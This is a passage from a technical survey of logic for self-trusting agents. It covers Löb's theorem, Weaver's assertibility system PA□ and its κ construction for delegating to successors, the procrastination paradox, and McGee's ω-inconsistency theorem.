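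The paradox depends on what "valid" means. *On Adding a Validity Predicate to PA* (2011) shows that if "valid" means deducible in pure first-order logic, PA can define the predicate, and no contradiction arises unless PA is already inconsistent. The validity proof principle does not apply to an argument that uses the equivalence between π and Val(π, ⊥), because that equivalence is a fact of arithmetic, not of pure logic.

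The agent, however, cares about what its successor can prove from axioms that include arithmetic. Hartry Field also considers this interpretation in *Disarming a Paradox of Validity*. If Val describes provability in the system T that we use, validity proof holds, but detachment fails by Gödel's second theorem. If we reason in a stronger system that proves T sound, detachment holds, but validity proof fails because we can prove sentences that T cannot. The agent in PA₁ is in the second position. Field concludes that no reading makes both principles attractive. A defender of naive validity could reply that validity is not provability in any system with a computable list of axioms, but this would not help an agent, which needs proofs that a program can check.

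Field grants that one might construct a weak arithmetic without contraction that assumes its own soundness, but doubts that many people would find this worthwhile. He also suggests that the disagreement about contraction may be largely verbal. Opponents of contraction accept the inference to B from A ⊗ (A → B) but not from A & (A → B). One could equally well describe them as keeping contraction and restricting ordinary modus ponens, which would make their position closer to Priest's than it first appears.

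Dropping contraction may also fail to remove all such paradoxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Porter (2023) constructs a version of the paradox that remains without contraction. It uses a further predicate for the validity of meta-inferences, which lead from some valid arguments to others.

### Approving a successor

The agent's argument for approving its successor also uses an assumption twice. The successor takes action a only if it has proved the licence a → G, so a → □(a → G). By the reflection schema, □(a → G) → (a → G). Together these give a → (a → G), and the agent needs contraction to reach a → G. The argument uses a first to infer that a proof exists, and then to derive G from a → G.

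Allowing contraction for sentences about actions is unsafe if the successor also takes action a whenever it can prove the licence. A designer might want to allow it because these sentences seem to be ordinary facts.

1. a → (a → G) (as above)
2. a → G (contraction for a)
3. □(a → G) (necessitation)
4. a (the successor acts whenever it can prove the licence)
5. G (modus ponens, from lines 2 and 4)

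This argument works for any goal G, including an impossible one, so the agent's system would be inconsistent. The successor's program makes the sentence a equivalent to □(a → G), which turns a description of the successor's behaviour into a self-referential sentence of the kind that Curry and Löb used.

The agent could still reach G if it derived □(a → G) ⊗ a from the single assumption that it builds the successor, treating the successor's proof and its action as separate resources. F cannot settle whether this derivation is possible, because F cannot describe programs.

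For the same reason, it is not yet known whether this approach passes the test of inheritance. In PA₁, □ covers only a weaker part of the system, but in the extended version of F, necessitation also applies to the new axioms, so □ covers the whole system. This is the form of self-trust the agent wants, but nobody has shown that an arithmetic can have it. Reliability is also unknown, since it requires an arithmetic whose theorems are true of the ordinary numbers.

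## Giving up excluded middle: assertibility in place of truth

Nobody has yet built a suitable arithmetic without contraction, but arithmetic without excluded middle has existed since the 1930s. It uses intuitionistic logic, in which one may assert "A or B" only with a proof of A or a proof of B. For many sentences A, nobody has a proof of either A or ¬A, so excluded middle is not a general law. An agent that made only this change would still face Löb's theorem. Weaver's 2013 proposal combines intuitionistic logic with a new predicate, "is assertible", and a new rule for when an agent may act.

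### Löb's theorem in constructive arithmetic

Heyting arithmetic (HA) has the same axioms as PA but uses intuitionistic logic. Like PA, it can code proofs as numbers and check them by computation. *Lewis meets Brouwer* (2017) describes Löb's proof as fully constructive and notes that it works even in much weaker constructive theories. According to *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026), HA's provability principles include those of iGL, the intuitionistic version of GL, which keeps the axiom expressing Löb's theorem.

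A different proof of Löb's theorem, by Saul Kripke, does need classical logic. Suppose T proves □A → A. If we add ¬A to T as an axiom, the extended system proves ¬□A. Classically, ¬□A is equivalent to the consistency of the extended system, so the system proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, is inconsistent. T therefore proves ¬¬A, and classically A follows. Intuitionistically, ¬¬A means only that assuming ¬A leads to a contradiction, so the argument doesn't establish A. The failure of Kripke's proof doesn't help the agent, because Löb's own proof still works.

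Constructive arithmetic can, however, accommodate the converse of the reflection schema, the principle that everything true is provable. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) describes HA⋆, which extends HA with every sentence A → □A, where □ means provability in HA⋆ itself. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) studies the logic of this principle. Weaver's system contains the same principle, with assertibility in place of provability.

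### Axioms for assertibility

A sentence is assertible, in Weaver's sense, if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics this justification is a proof, and it isn't confined to a fixed list of axioms. Someone who accepts PA can go on to accept that PA is consistent, and then use that statement in further proofs.

Weaver writes □A for "A is assertible", so this section uses Prov(A) for formal provability. The system PA□ consists of PA, the predicate □, and the axioms for □ below. The predicate applies to all sentences of PA□, including those that contain □.

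- □(A ∨ B) ↔ □A ∨ □B.
- □(A ∧ B) ↔ □A ∧ □B.
- If □A(n) for some number n, then □(for some n, A(n)).
- □(for every n, A(n)) if and only if □A(n) for every number n.
- Distribution: □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Capture: A → □A.

PA□ keeps excluded middle for sentences of ordinary arithmetic and drops it only for sentences that contain □. It also deliberately omits release (□A → A), the reflection schema for assertibility.

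Weaver (2011), in *The semantic conception of proof*, justifies these axioms by appealing to what a proof must be. A proof must be recognisable as a proof, so anyone who has a proof of A can establish that A is provable, which gives capture. A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of the two. The axiom for "every" requires that proofs can be infinitely long, so that we can join the proofs of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on into one.

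Formal provability does not obey all of these axioms. Whenever HA proves "A or B", it proves A or proves B, but *Hard Provability Logics* (2019) notes that □(A ∨ B) → □A ∨ □B is not a valid principle of provability in HA. The axiom for "every" fails for PA. For each number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it does not prove that no number codes such a proof, which would establish PA's own consistency.

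Weaver doubts excluded middle for sentences about assertibility because two supposed proofs might each depend on whether the other is valid, leaving neither with a definite status. Release is suspect for a related reason. Accepting it means trusting every proof at once, including proofs that use release. Weaver compares this to adding an axiom to a formal system which states that the system, including the new axiom, is consistent.

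### "I am not assertible"

Let L be equivalent to ¬□L, so that L denies its own assertibility. PA□ proves the following.

1. Suppose L. Then ¬□L, by the definition of L.
2. By capture, the same supposition gives □L.
3. Lines 1 and 2 contradict each other, so ¬L.
4. □¬L (capture, from line 3).
5. □L → □⊥ (line 4, since L and ¬L together imply ⊥).

The reasoning stops there. Since L is equivalent to ¬□L, line 3 also gives ¬¬□L. So it is not the case that L is not assertible, and if L is assertible, then so is a contradiction. Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, calls such a claim of assertibility "anomalous" and admits that this is "not a happy conclusion", although no actual contradiction follows.

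Release would produce a contradiction. It gives □L → L, which together with ¬L yields ¬□L. Since ¬□L is equivalent to L, the system would prove both L and ¬L. This is Montague's argument with assertibility in place of knowledge, and it does not use excluded middle.

With excluded middle, the system would prove □⊥, meaning that 0 = 1 is assertible, without proving 0 = 1 itself. Excluded middle gives □L or ¬□L. If □L holds, line 5 gives □⊥. If ¬□L holds, then L holds, which contradicts line 3, so □⊥ follows again. An agent that acts on assertible sentences would then have permission to do anything.

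In *Paradox and Belief*, Caie (2011) makes a parallel proposal that principles of rationality which conflict in classical logic can all be kept if statements about what an agent believes need not obey classical logic.

The trouble with release extends beyond L. Capture gives both necessitation and positive introspection for □, so Löb's theorem applies to assertibility too. PA□ proves a stronger version. For any sentence A, let S be a sentence equivalent to □S → A.

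1. S → A (given S, capture gives □S, and the two together give A)
2. □S → □A (line 1, capture and distribution)
3. Suppose □A → A. Then □S → A, by line 2.
4. This is equivalent to S, so A follows by line 1.
5. (□A → A) → A (lines 3 and 4)

When A is ⊥, line 5 becomes ¬(□⊥ → ⊥), or ¬¬□⊥. PA□ therefore refutes release for 0 = 1, the instance a trusting agent would most want. Weaver (2025) accepts this consequence in *Truth and meaningfulness*. A rationally compelling proof that zero equals one would be outrageous, but "'outrageous' does not entail 'false'", and nobody has an outside guarantee that the axioms people come to accept will remain consistent. If we decide that no such proof can exist, we accept □⊥ → ⊥, and 0 = 1 follows.

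### What the system proves about itself

PA□ contains one more axiom, the jump axiom, which states that all the other axioms are assertible. Capture already gives this for each axiom separately, but there are infinitely many of them and the agent needs a single statement that covers them all. With the jump axiom, PA□ proves that every one of its own theorems is assertible:

For every sentence A, Prov(A) → □A.

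Weaver calls this assertible soundness and proves it by induction on the lines of a formal proof. The jump axiom makes the axioms assertible, and capture makes the jump axiom itself assertible. Every other line follows by modus ponens from two earlier lines, and if A and A → B are assertible, distribution makes B assertible. The same argument failed for the set H of truth principles because an agent reasoning in H could prove that one of its own axioms was not true.

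PA□ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. If a number n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA□, the system can prove this by computation. If n does code such a proof, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. Either way, PA□ proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and PA□ can itself carry out this reasoning for all n. By assertible soundness, each of these statements is assertible, and by the axiom for "every", so is the statement that no n codes such a proof. The consistency statement remains unprovable, by Gödel's theorem.

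All this would be worthless if the system could prove falsehoods assertible. Weaver's second theorem rules this out for arithmetic. If A is a false arithmetical sentence, PA□ proves neither A nor A preceded by any number of boxes (□A, □□A, and so on).

The proof classifies sentences as false in stages. At stage 0, every false sentence of arithmetic counts as false, and no sentence of the form □A does. At each later stage, □A counts as false if A did at the previous stage. "A or B" counts as false if both parts do. A → B counts as false if, at that stage or an earlier one, B counted as false and A did not. Once a sentence counts as false, it does so at all later stages. No axiom of PA□ ever counts as false, and applying modus ponens to sentences that never count as false never yields one that does, so no theorem counts as false. A false arithmetical sentence A counts as false at stage 0, □A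 at stage 1, □□A at stage 2, and so on, so none of them is a theorem.

The sentence □⊥ shows how this classification differs from ordinary truth and falsity. At stage 0, ⊥ counts as false but □⊥ does not, so the negation □⊥ → ⊥ counts as false from then on. At stage 1, □⊥ counts as false too. PA□ therefore proves neither □⊥ nor its negation, and the instance of excluded middle □⊥ ∨ ¬□⊥ also counts as false.

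The construction works for any system that extends PA with a computable list of axioms, but the second theorem requires that system to be sound. Suppose we start from PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This system is consistent if PA is, but it proves that 0 = 1 is provable, so by assertible soundness the extended system proves □(0 = 1).

### The box rule

Assertible soundness alone does not let the agent act, because only ordinary sentences license its actions. Weaver therefore adds the box rule, under which □A licenses any action that the sentence A licenses. Weaver applies the rule to four situations in which an ordinary agent cannot act on what it knows.

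Weaver uses "naturalistic trust" for the case in which the assistant reports that it has proved A, and "reflective trust" for the case of the astronomically long proof. In both cases, Prov(A) gives □A, and the box rule permits the action.

Reflectively coherent trust concerns a licence of the form "for every n, A(n)". The agent may know that each instance is provable without being able to prove the general statement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could design a system in which the general statement always follows from this knowledge. Weaver shows that no consistent system of the usual kind has this property, because such a system would prove its own consistency. In PA□, the agent can infer that each instance is assertible, and the axiom for "every" then makes the general statement assertible.

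Disjunctive trust defeats an agent programmed simply to accept Prov(A) in place of A. In Muehlhauser's interview, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver describes an agent that wants to build a spaceship and must first establish A, that the ship will not blow up. The agent has proved that A holds if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that A is provable if the hypothesis is false. When Weaver gave the example, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true. But it is equivalent to a statement of arithmetic, and PA□ keeps excluded middle for such statements, so the agent can reason as follows.

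1. A ∨ Prov(A) (from the two cases)
2. A → □A (capture)
3. Prov(A) → □A (assertible soundness)
4. □A (lines 1 to 3)
5. The agent may build the ship (box rule, from line 4)

The agent never finds out whether A or Prov(A) gave it permission.

Weaver shows why the agent should not use a cruder rule that deletes every provability predicate from a theorem and lets the agent act on what remains. PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Deleting the provability predicates turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. The box rule does not produce this false statement, because Prov(A) implies □A but not the reverse, and no axiom allows one to pass from □A → □B to □(A → B).

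In other systems Weaver includes release as a rule of inference, which lets one infer A once □A is a theorem. This rule causes a contradiction in an ordinary system but not in these, because the contradiction depends on □□⊥ → □⊥, which Weaver classifies as false and which is therefore not a theorem. Weaver omits the rule from PA□ because it complicates assertible soundness. If a proof of A used the rule k times, one could infer only a sentence with k + 1 boxes in front of A.

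### Trust, or a wider licence?

PA□ does not prove the reflection schema for either Prov or □, because Löb's theorem applies to both, so it fails the test of acceptance. It passes the test of use only because the designer changed what counts as a licence. In the interview, Weaver acknowledges that "we still can't infer A".

The designer can justify the change by the second theorem. If an agent's licences are arithmetical and its base system is sound, everything it acts on is true, however many boxes precede it. The agent cannot give this justification itself. For an arithmetical sentence A, it can prove □A → (A ∨ □⊥). By excluded middle, either A or ¬A holds. If ¬A holds, capture gives □¬A, which together with □A makes a contradiction assertible. So the agent can prove that acting on □A is safe unless 0 = 1 is assertible, but if it could also prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible, PA□ would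 be inconsistent.

The axioms also do little to fix the meaning of "assertible". Weaver points out that any model of the base system becomes a model of the extended system if every sentence is counted as assertible. Under that interpretation, assertible soundness is true but trivial. The box rule is safe because of the designer's proof that PA□ never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, and that proof assumes the base system is sound.

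An agent without the box rule also depends less on this assumption. In the system that begins with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, such an agent may act on some false licences. But the agent cannot prove all of them as long as the system is consistent. With the box rule, it could take any action, because □(0 = 1) makes every sentence assertible.

The box rule lets the agent use results from an assistant that reasons in the agent's own full system, whereas the agent in PA₁ could rely only on proofs in PA. This removes a real restriction but falls short of full trust. A successor that acts for itself requires a further construction, in which Weaver gives each agent a different licence.

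### What a weaker logic of truth costs

Weaver's □ lacks release, so it is not a truth predicate. Other logicians keep a predicate for which A and "A is true" are interchangeable, and weaken the logic to avoid the liar paradox. They have used transfinite induction to measure how much ordinary arithmetic is lost as a result.

Ordinary induction proves that every number has a property by showing that each number has it if all smaller numbers do. Transfinite induction extends this to ordinals, which continue the series beyond the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal is ω, ω^ω is much larger, and ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. A theory is stronger the further up the ordinals it can prove transfinite induction, and Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA can prove it up to every ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself.

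In *On the costs of nonclassical logic* (2018), Halbach and Nicolai compare two theories based on Kripke's 1975 account of truth, in which the liar sentence need not be either true or false. Feferman's theory KF describes this account in classical logic. PKF, which Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten introduced in 2006, uses a logic in which a sentence can be neither true nor false, or both true and false. The table shows the ordinals below which each theory proves transfinite induction, according to Halbach and Nicolai.

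| Sentences to which induction applies | KF | PKF |
|---|---|---|
| Those that may mention truth | ε₀ | ω^ω |
| Those of pure arithmetic | φ_ε₀(0) | φ_ω(0) |

Both ordinals in the last row are larger than ε₀, so each theory proves more arithmetic than PA. But KF proves much more than PKF, including that PKF is consistent.

The difference comes from the logic's effect on induction. If induction applies only to sentences that do not mention truth, the theorems of PKF are exactly the sentences that KF proves to be true. This match fails only when induction also covers sentences about truth. PKF then has induction only as a rule for passing from one proved result to another, and the usual "if...then" statement of induction is unsound in its logic.

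Some philosophers regard this as a minor loss because they give up classical logic only for truth and keep it for mathematics. Halbach and Nicolai reply that mathematicians use induction with any vocabulary, without a new justification for each subject, and that the lost theorems include sentences of pure arithmetic. They concede that this will not persuade anyone who thinks classical reasoning about truth is incorrect.

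Fischer (2022), in *Is the HYPE about strength warranted?*, agrees that the loss is serious but also criticizes KF. If we add the axiom that no sentence and its negation are both true, KF proves the liar sentence and also proves that the liar sentence is not true. Adding the statement that everything KF proves is true makes the theory inconsistent. An agent that chose KF for its strength could not consistently assert that its own theorems were true.

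Others have tried to recover the lost strength without returning to classical logic. Nicolai extends PKF by assuming the missing transfinite induction below ε₀, which Fischer considers ad hoc. Field adds a predicate for the sentences that behave classically. *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017) starts from a simple theory of truth and repeatedly adds reflection principles, which takes the theory beyond ω^ω.

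In *Nonclassical truth with classical strength*, Fischer, Nicolai and Dopico Fernandez (2020) add a conditional from the logic HYPE that is similar to the intuitionistic one. With it they can reproduce Gentzen's argument, and the resulting theory is as strong as KF. However, A and "A is true" are interchangeable only when A does not contain the new conditional.

Weaver's system, PA□, keeps the transfinite induction that PKF loses. Fischer notes that intuitionistic logic is enough for Gentzen's argument, and PA□ has full induction for sentences that contain □. It can therefore prove transfinite induction for sentences about assertibility up to every ordinal below ε₀, as a classical theory would.

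But PA□ does not gain the additional arithmetic that a truth predicate gives KF or even PKF. Any model of PA becomes a model of PA□ if every sentence counts as assertible, so PA□ proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove. Its additional theorems all contain □. For instance, PA□ proves that the consistency of PA is assertible, but not that PA is consistent. The agent can still combine such results by distribution, and if it derives □A for a licence A, the box rule lets it act.

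## Letting the successor act: Weaver's construction and endless delegation

The box rule lets an agent act on an assistant's proofs, but an agent must approve a successor that acts for itself before knowing which actions the successor will take. Weaver first suggests forbidding the successor to act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. To let the successor act, Weaver changes the licence a second time.

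### One box for each handover

Let M₁ be the agent, M₂ its successor and G their goal. Suppose both reason in PA□ and use the ordinary licence a → G. M₁ knows that M₂, once activated, will take some action a for which it has proved a → G. Assertible soundness gives □(a → G). Since M₂ takes the action, capture gives □a, and distribution then gives □G. M₁ has therefore proved "if I activate M₂, then □G", but its licence requires "if I activate M₂, then G". The box rule does not help, because it applies only to a box in front of the whole conditional, and no axiom moves the box there.

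M₁ could activate M₂ if M₁ only had to prove a → □G. M₂ would then be unable to activate an agent like itself, so a longer chain of successors needs a first agent that accepts more boxes. In Muehlhauser's interview, Weaver describes an agent that accepts □⁹G, which is G with nine boxes in front. It can build a successor that accepts only □⁸G, which can build one that accepts □⁷G, and so on. After nine handovers, the last agent must prove a → G, with no boxes, and pursue the goal without delegating it.

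Such a line is reliable if its actions and goal can be described in arithmetic and the base system is sound. If an agent took action a and G were false, its licence, a → □⁹G, would count as false at stage 9 of Weaver's classification, so it could not be a theorem. The agents also keep all their axioms, unlike those in the series that descends from T₇, and only the licence becomes stricter.

An endless line of agents cannot count down in this way. The simplest alternative would be to give every agent the same licence, a → L, for some fixed condition L. M₁ could approve M₂ if it could infer L from □L. But PA□ proves (□L → L) → L, the strong version of Löb's theorem, so allowing that inference would make L a theorem and let every agent do anything. The licences therefore have to differ, and each agent's condition must follow from the assertibility of the next agent's condition.

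### The κ construction

Weaver adds an endless list of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on to the base system, with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. The resulting system, with assertibility added as before, is here called the κ-system. All the agents reason in it. Mᵢ may take an action a once it has proved

a → □^κᵢ G

in which κᵢ gives the number of boxes. Arithmetic can express this by means of a function that turns a number k into the code of the sentence consisting of k boxes followed by G.

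M₁ has to know two things about M₂:

- M₂ takes an action a only if the κ-system proves a → □^κ₂ G.
- If M₁ activates M₂, then M₂ will take some action.

M₁ can establish the first by reading M₂'s program. Weaver suggests that the second might be trivial if a brute-force way of achieving G exists and M₂'s task is to look for an efficient one. Alternatively, the designer could define G so that an exhaustive but unsuccessful search counts as an acceptable outcome. M₁ can now reason as follows.

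1. Suppose that M₁ activates M₂. Then M₂ takes some action a, and Prov(a → □^κ₂ G).
2. □(a → □^κ₂ G) (assertible soundness)
3. □a (capture)
4. □□^κ₂ G (distribution, from lines 2 and 3)
5. □^κ₁ G (line 4, since κ₁ = κ₂ + 1)

This proves "if M₁ activates M₂, then □^κ₁ G", which permits M₁ to activate M₂. M₂ can approve M₃ in the same way, using κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and the sequence of successors never has to end.

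Line 3 applies capture to a physical event, so it assumes that whenever M₂ acts, there is a perfect justification for saying so. This is plausible if the environment is a computation that the agent could in principle follow.

The construction appears to pass the test of inheritance. Later agents seem to have stricter licences, but Weaver argues that the licences are effectively equivalent because the constants have no definite values. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Weaver explains that replacing κ with κ + 1 turns each agent into its predecessor without changing what it can prove. However, the licences do not satisfy the box rule. Weaver mentions that transfinite numbers of boxes could accommodate it, but does not pursue the idea.

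### What the equations cost

No ordinary numbers satisfy all the κ-equations. If κ₁ were 100, then κ₁₀₁ would be 0 and there would be no number left for κ₁₀₂. The equations are still consistent with the base system, because any one proof uses only finitely many of them, and a large enough value for κ₁ satisfies those. In a model of all the equations, κ₁ is a nonstandard number, greater than every ordinary number. Weaver suggests thinking of it as "some unspecified very large number". But unlike □⁹G, □^κ₁ G is not a definite claim about assertibility, so it is unclear what an agent has established when it proves its licence.

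The box rule was safe because PA□ never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, which is Weaver's second theorem. Weaver assumes that versions of both theorems hold for the κ-system. The first does hold, because the jump axiom covers the κ-equations along with the other axioms, but this also makes the second fail. The following argument for the failure uses only Weaver's axioms, though Weaver does not give it and it does not seem to have been published.

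1. For every n, Prov(κ₁ ≥ n). (The first n equations give κ₁ = κₙ₊₁ + n.)
2. For every n, □(κ₁ ≥ n). (assertible soundness)
3. □(for every n, κ₁ ≥ n) (the axiom for "every")
4. □(κ₁ ≥ κ₁ + 1) (line 3, with κ₁ + 1 for n)
5. □(0 = 1) (line 4 and arithmetic)

Since 0 = 1 implies everything, every sentence is assertible, including G preceded by κ₂ boxes. Saying that this sentence is assertible adds one more box, so □^κ₁ G is a theorem. The κ-system therefore proves a → □^κ₁ G for every action a, even one that makes G impossible, and so licenses every action. The system remains consistent because it still has models in which every sentence counts as assertible.

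Leaving the κ-equations out of the jump axiom restores the second theorem, because a proof uses only finitely many equations, and the constants in them can stand for ordinary numbers. But M₁ then loses assertible soundness for proofs that may use any of the equations, which line 2 of its argument for M₂ requires. M₁ keeps assertible soundness for proofs that use only the first N equations, for any fixed N. Agents restricted to those equations can hand over N times, which is no more than the line starting from □⁹G achieves with ordinary numbers.

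### The procrastination paradox

A better replacement for the κ-equations would not make the construction reliable, because M₁ would also use its argument to approve successors that never get anything done. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 technical note *The Procrastination Paradox* describes this problem using an agent that keeps leaving a button for its later self to press.

Fallenstein and Soares formalise the paradox with an agent that has two actions. Pressing has utility 1 and is the fallback. Waiting has the utility of whatever action the same program takes next. If the agent has the reflection schema for its own system, it can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing, so it waits. The definition then requires only that the utility of waiting equal itself, which any value satisfies. The formal set-up does not treat waiting for ever as a failure.

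Weaver's second assumption leaves a similar gap. It requires M₂ to take some action, but activating M₃ counts as one. In Muehlhauser's interview, Weaver cites the "procrastination problem" as a reason to doubt that an agent should be free to delegate its goals to a duplicate, but he does not apply it to the construction. To apply it there, let G be "some agent presses the button", and assume the following.

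- The line of agents has no end, and G sets no deadline.
- Each agent first searches, up to a time limit, for a licence to activate the next agent. If it finds none, it presses the button.
- The time limit is long enough to find the five-line argument above.

Pressing always has a provable licence, since it makes G true and capture then adds as many boxes as the licence requires. M₂ will therefore either press or activate M₃, with a licence for either action. M₁ can verify this from M₂'s program, so both of Weaver's assumptions hold. M₁ then finds the five-line argument and activates M₂ instead of pressing. Every later agent does the same, so no agent ever presses and G is false, although each agent had a proved licence.

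If the system describes all the agents' programs, M₁ can also follow this reasoning and prove that nobody will press the button. M₁ still keeps its licence, because ¬G and □^κ₁ G together imply only that a contradiction is assertible to degree κ₁, which Weaver's axioms do not rule out.

The paradox also arises without formal proofs. An AI Alignment Forum post, *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, reproduces it with an oracle that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent must press if the probability that a later agent presses is below 1, and otherwise may press or not. The only consistent answer is that this probability is 1 at every stage. Every agent is then free not to press, so the oracle can assign probability 1 to a press that never happens.

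A commenter on the post compares the agents' reasoning to an induction with steps but no base case. If the relation between agents and successors is well-founded, so that every line of successors ends, the last agent has nobody to rely on and presses the button. The line that starts from □⁹G avoids the paradox this way. Another commenter finds it hard to take seriously a problem that arises only with infinite time. A reply says that people see at once that they must press the button, even in the infinite case, so a formal system that doesn't yield this conclusion fails to capture how people reason. A more specific worry for an agent that acts on proofs is that the system it trusts proves something false.

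### Pressed at some time, but at no particular time

The falsehood is easiest to find in a line of agents that use classical theories and ordinary proofs. Suppose agent i reasons in a theory Tᵢ that proves the reflection schema for Tᵢ₊₁. Agent i presses the button unless it finds a proof in Tᵢ, within its time limit, that some later agent will press it, in which case it waits. Tᵢ can prove that agent i + 1 will either press or find a proof in Tᵢ₊₁ that a later agent will press. By reflection, the conclusion of that proof is true, so some agent after i presses in either case. If the time limits are long enough, every agent finds this argument and waits.

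T₀ therefore proves that some later agent presses. For each later agent, T₀ also proves that this agent does not press, because it can verify the agent's finite run by computation. No two of these theorems contradict each other, so T₀ may be consistent, but it is ω-inconsistent.

Albert Visser constructed an endless chain of this kind, and Łełyk and Walsh (2025) rebuild it in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* over a weak arithmetic called BΣ₁. If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF (set theory without the axiom of choice), the nth theory, Tₙ, is BΣ₁ plus the reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁. Otherwise, Tₙ is just BΣ₁.

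To see that T₀ is consistent, suppose that ZF is inconsistent. The chain then ends in BΣ₁ after finitely many steps, and ZF can prove that a finite stack of reflection schemas over BΣ₁ is consistent. ZF therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could verify this by computation and would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

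A theory is 1-consistent if, whenever it proves that some number has a property that a computer can check, such a number exists. Visser's theories are not 1-consistent, and one of the false sentences they prove appears in the button example.

Łełyk and Walsh also report an earlier theorem of Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh that there is a computable chain of 1-consistent theories, each proving that the next is 1-consistent. Agents that use this chain can reason about the button as before, but now their conclusion must be true, so some agent presses it. An agent presses only when its search fails, so whatever ordinary formula the designer uses to set the time limits, some agents must run out of time before they find the proof.

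The next level up is 2-consistency. A 2-consistent theory is also right about sentences of the form "for some m, every n stands in relation R to m", where a computer can check R. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no computable chain of 2-consistent theories exists in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Sound theories are 2-consistent, so an endless computable line of agents with sound theories cannot have full reflection at every step.

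Sound theories can support endless trust for a narrower class of goals. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines Tₙ as PA plus the axiom "if n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". PA can prove the condition for each individual n, so each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA cannot prove the condition for all n at once.

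Consistency is enough for a goal such as "the world is not destroyed at any time", provided that a computer can check whether the goal has held until any given time. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a false sentence of this kind, it would also prove that the sentence fails at a particular time, and so would be inconsistent. Tₙ can therefore trust Tₙ₊₁ about goals of this form. The argument does not extend to "somebody will press the button", because no finite computation can refute that sentence.

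Each agent in this line is slightly weaker than the one before it, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ does not. But the ordinals that measure the theories' strength cannot decrease forever, so Fallenstein concludes that from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal.

Fallenstein and Soares bring other goals into this form by discounting later rewards. One action is then at least as good as another if, at every time, its total so far is no further behind than later rewards could make up. A computer can check this condition for any given time. Discounting also removes the indifference behind the paradox, because pressing the button now is worth more than pressing it later.

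### McGee's theorem

An agent can also have an ω-inconsistent theory without any line of successors. The philosopher Vann McGee proved this for theories of truth in *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985). The theorem concerns any theory in classical logic that contains a small amount of arithmetic and has a predicate T that obeys necessitation, distribution and two further principles:

- Consistency: T(¬φ) → ¬T(φ).
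- The principle for "every": if T(P(n)) holds for every number n, then T(for every n, P(n)).

Every such theory is ω-inconsistent. The conditions include neither the reflection schema nor positive introspection.

*A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (Stern 2017) gives a short proof. Like Weaver's licence, the proof uses a function that puts any given number of predicates in front of a sentence. Let T^ω(φ) mean that T(φ), T(T(φ)), T(T(T(φ))) and so on all hold. If they do, then each of these sentences is true, and by the principle for "every" so is their generalisation. Hence T^ω(φ) implies T(T^ω(φ)). Let γ be equivalent to ¬T^ω(γ).

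1. T(γ) → T(¬T^ω(γ)) (definition of γ, necessitation and distribution)
2. T(γ) → ¬T(T^ω(γ)) (consistency, from line 1)
3. T(γ) → ¬T^ω(γ) (line 2, since T^ω(γ) implies T(T^ω(γ)))
4. T^ω(γ) → ¬T^ω(γ) (line 3, since T^ω(γ) implies T(γ))
5. ¬T^ω(γ) (line 4)
6. γ (line 5 and the definition of γ)

By line 5, at least one of the sentences T(γ), T(T(γ)), T(T(T(γ))) and so on fails. But applying necessitation to line 6 proves the first sentence, applying it again proves the second, and enough applications prove any particular one. The theory resembles an agent that proves somebody will press the button and also proves, for each agent, that it will not.

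Stern also derives the theorem from Löb's. Suppose we add a rule for inferring "every number has P" from proofs of P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. The predicate T^ω then satisfies all three principles that Löb's proof uses, including positive introspection, even if T does not. The consistency principle implies that T^ω(0 = 1) is false, so by Löb's theorem the extended theory proves 0 = 1. An agent that gives up positive introspection for its beliefs therefore recovers it for what it believes, believes that it believes, and so on without end. Stern credits Hannes Leitgeb with making essentially the same point in 2001.

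The table applies McGee's conditions to the logics discussed so far.

| System | Missing condition | ω-inconsistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent belief without positive introspection, with the principle for "every" | None | Yes |
| Friedman–Sheard truth, and Gorbow's KT, which contains it | None | Yes |
| PA₁, with □ for provability in PA | Necessitation and the principle for "every" | No, because it is sound |
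| Set H of truth principles | Necessitation | The theorem does not decide |
| Priest's theory Θ | Classical logic | Yes, for another reason |
| Affine logic | Contraction | The theorem does not decide |
| PA□ with a sound base | Consistency and classical logic | No |
| The κ-system | Consistency and classical logic | Yes, because of the κ-equations |

Θ is ω-inconsistent because, in the example with sixteen numbers, it contains "some number x satisfies x + 6 = x" and also denies, for each ordinary number, that it satisfies the equation. In affine logic, McGee's proof stops at line 4 because the step to line 5 uses the assumption T^ω(γ) twice. That does not make the approach safe, because the sentence K had no possible value over the ordinary numbers in the model for affine logic.

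Some non-classical theories avoid this problem. Fjellstad (2016) quotes a passage contrasting the Friedman–Sheard theory, which has no model in the ordinary numbers, with a theory called STT, which has one even though A and "A is true" are interchangeable in it. With arithmetic and principles for the connectives added, STT seems to meet all of McGee's conditions and more, but its logic is not classical.

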